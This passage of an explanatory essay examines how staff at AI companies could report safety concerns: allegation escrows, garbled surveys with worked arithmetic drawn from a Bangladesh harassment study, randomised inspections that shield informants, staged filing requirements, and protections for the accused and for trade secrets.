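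Waiting for a match can also be dangerous. If the model in the test report could help someone attack a hospital next week, an anonymous phone call today would be better than a matched report in six months. An AI escrow could ask the depositor whether the danger is immediate and, if so, offer a lawyer or a regulator's number the same day. For other reports, it could set a deadline, such as 30 days, and then ask whether the depositor wants to go ahead alone.

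An escrow that matches reports by the name of the accused also cannot match the evaluator's report if it names nobody. A colleague might deposit a report about the same release but blame a particular manager, and the escrow would not match the two.

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built prototypes for Psst that instead match reports by company and type of issue. This would let the evaluator's report match the colleague's, but a label as broad as "AI safety" could also match two unrelated concerns at a large company. Adding the model's name and release date would reduce false matches but make the label more revealing.

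An escrow also has to prevent its own staff from exposing people. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) proposes splitting the job among organisations with different interests, so that no single one has to be trusted with an accuser's identity or allegation. Each accuser also chooses how many others must come forward before their allegation is released. ASML's prototype encrypts each report and spreads fragments across independent servers, which release them to the recipient only when enough matching reports have arrived. Psst's current system requires more trust because its lawyers hold the key.

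ASML has also built ways for people to prove where they work without giving their names. In one method, the person sends a harmless-looking grocery list from a work email account, and software checks the email's digital signature. Another method checks that the person is connecting from the company's network. These methods could keep outsiders from filing false deposits. However, they require insiders to use their employer's systems, and Psst tells depositors to avoid work devices and networks.

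### Hiding answers among random ones

A survey can protect people who report misconduct without waiting for a second report. Suppose it asks staff whether a manager has pressed them to cut short a safety test. The software keeps every "yes" but changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes", without recording which ones it changed. Economists call this garbling. Staff know in advance that this will happen, so anyone whose recorded answer is "yes" can plausibly say the software changed it.

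If *t* is the true share of "yes" answers and *g* is the share of "no" answers that the software changes, the recorded share *R* is:

*R* = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *g*

With a true rate of 5% and a 20% chance of changing each "no", the recorded rate is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.20), or 24%. Only 5 of those 24 percentage points are genuine, so a recorded "yes" has about a 21% chance of being real. Anyone who knows *g* can still recover the true rate for the whole group:

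*t* = (*R* − *g*) / (1 − *g*) = (0.24 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.05

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested garbling in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023). They worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh and randomly assigned workers to different versions of a phone survey about harassment by managers. Garbling greatly increased reporting, after the researchers corrected for the false "yes" answers it added.

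| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Approximate rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

Having interviewers build rapport with workers did not significantly increase reporting, and neither did leaving workers' teams unrecorded. Workers may have found being able to deny a "yes" more reassuring than a promise of confidentiality.

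The researchers could not check each answer, and garbling also makes it safer to give a false "yes". Some of the increase could come from false reports, although the workers had no obvious reason to invent harassment in an anonymised count. The study also found that victims were often isolated within their teams, so an escrow that required a second complaint from the same team would have missed many of them.

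### Why garbling would lose the test report

Suppose a team of 20 takes the survey and only the evaluator has a genuine "yes". On average, the software changes 3.8 of the other 19 answers to "yes", for a total of 4.8, compared with four for a team with nothing to report. Random variation is much larger than that difference. A team with nothing to report would record five or more "yes" answers about 37% of the time, compared with about 54% for the evaluator's team. A regulator that inspected every team with five or more would waste many inspections and still miss almost half of the teams with one genuine report.

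The software could instead change exactly four "no" answers to "yes" in every team. Five recorded "yes" answers would then mean one genuine report, and each of those five people would have a 20% chance of having made it. But if the company saw the total, it would know that somebody on the team had reported a problem, and it might already suspect who.

Garbling works better for problems that many people experience. In a survey of 1,000 employees with a true rate of 5%, the estimate would usually fall within about 3.3 percentage points of the truth. Getting the same precision as an ordinary survey in which everyone answered honestly would take about six times as many people. Suitable questions for staff at AI companies might include:

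- Has anyone pressed you to shorten or skip a safety test in the past six months?
- Has a manager discouraged you from writing down a safety concern?
- Have you seen a release go ahead before its required safety review was finished?

Each question has a yes-or-no answer and reveals no technical secret. An outside organisation should run the survey, because staff may not believe that their employer's software discards the original answers. If 15% of staff at one company had seen a release go ahead without a finished review, compared with 5% at its competitors, a regulator would have a good reason to examine that company's release records. The regulator would not know from the survey which release to look at first, but the evaluator could tell it.

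A regulator can keep reports secret and still reveal them by acting on them. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyse a wrongdoer who cannot see reports but can see investigations, and who threatens to punish the likely informant if he is investigated. To protect informants, the authority must sometimes investigate when nobody has reported anything.

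Suppose one company in ten has an informant, and the regulator inspects 60% of those companies and 20% of the others. Only a quarter of the inspections would then follow a report, so an inspected company could not assume that an employee had talked. The regulator would mostly inspect companies that nobody had reported, though those inspections might also find unnoticed problems.

### Asking for more as a case becomes more serious

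An agency can also reduce the risk to reporters by delaying its filing requirements. It could accept almost any report at first, look for evidence itself, and ask for an oath only before taking formal action that relies on the reporter's word.

| Stage | What the reporter provides | What the agency does | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A description and, if possible, a way to reply | Acknowledges the report and asks questions | Nothing |
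| Preliminary inquiry | Answers, with documents optional | Consults experts and requests records | That the agency is examining a release or safety process |
| Formal action | A sworn statement, if the case relies on the reporter's account | Seeks a penalty or an order | The allegation and the evidence it must answer |

At intake, the evaluator would describe the two messages, the model and the missing safeguard. Agency staff could ask questions through an anonymous inbox like the European AI Office's. If the answers made sense, they could request the approval records for several of the company's releases, to avoid pointing to the evaluator's team. If those records proved that the company had skipped the safeguard, the agency would not need a sworn statement from the evaluator.

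The agency might still need the evaluator's testimony if the records were missing or the case depended on what a manager had said in a meeting. It could then explain the risks and ask for a sworn statement. If the evaluator refused, the formal case might end, but the agency could still use what it had learned to plan an inspection.

This approach takes staff time, but probably less than it seems. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a year and spends half an hour reading each, ten hours following up each of the best 100, and 300 hours investigating each of the best 20. Reading takes 500 of the 7,500 hours. If an oath at intake halved the number of reports, it would save 250 hours of reading, about 3% of the total, assuming 100 reports were still worth following up and 20 worth investigating. A true report of a dangerous model could easily be worth more than those 250 hours.

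Requiring an oath would save more if AI tools produced 100,000 reports instead of 1,000. The agency could also limit mass filing, as the SEC could, and use software to sort the reports, as long as staff regularly read a random sample of the rejected ones to see what the software was missing.

Ganz and Koch recommend that independent fact-finders oversee investigations, with clear deadlines and opportunities for the whistleblower to contribute. Deadlines matter especially when the filing requirements are low, because an agency could otherwise accept every report and leave them all unread. A reporter would then have taken a risk for nothing, like someone whose report in escrow is never matched.

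### Fairness to the accused

An escrow can put the accused at a disadvantage by preserving only one side's account. Ayres and Unkovic warn that an accuser may have a detailed record from years earlier, while an accused professor has to rely on fading memories. They suggest letting potential defendants deposit accounts too. An AI company could similarly file a sealed explanation with the regulator whenever it decided that a release did not need a safeguard in its framework. If someone later reported the omission, the regulator could read the company's reasoning from the time.

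Matching reports may also look more convincing than they are. Two colleagues can agree to make the same false accusation, or honestly repeat the same office rumour. Investigators should ask how each person knows what they reported, and should count two people who read the same message as one source for what it said. Ayres and Unkovic also warn that authorities with an escrow might take uncorroborated complaints less seriously. This would be bad for AI safety, where only one person may have seen the decisive test.

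A company or regulator should use garbled answers only to decide where to investigate, not to punish anyone. In the earlier example, four out of five recorded "yes" answers were false, so disciplining a manager because a small team recorded several of them would often punish someone who had done nothing wrong.

The staged approach delays telling the accused about an allegation, but it does not have to deny them a defence. A company that receives the allegation and evidence before any penalty can still challenge them. It may never learn who made the first report, but this matters less if the case relies on the company's own records. If the agency relies on the reporter's account, the company has a much stronger claim to know the reporter's identity and to question them.

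### Trade secrets and dangerous information

AI companies could reasonably object that a successful escrow would collect secrets from several competitors in one place. A thief might learn how a company trains its models, and a description of a missing safeguard could help someone exploit the gap. Splitting encrypted reports among several servers makes a single break-in less dangerous, but the final recipient can still read them.

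The best way to protect sensitive information is to collect less of it. Third Opinion asks for no secrets, and an escrow service could ask only for the model, the date and a short account of what went wrong. Evaluators would not need to submit test prompts that make the model help with an attack. A regulator that needed the prompts could get them from the company later and keep them on secure systems.

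Companies may still object to any unapproved contact with outsiders. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers after a leak investigation shows how seriously an employer can treat such contact, even when the employees deny revealing secrets. A company could reduce the uncertainty by stating in its policy that staff may, without permission, ask outside advisers general questions and speak to a lawyer. It could still forbid staff to disclose model designs except to authorities and lawyers whom the law allows them to tell.
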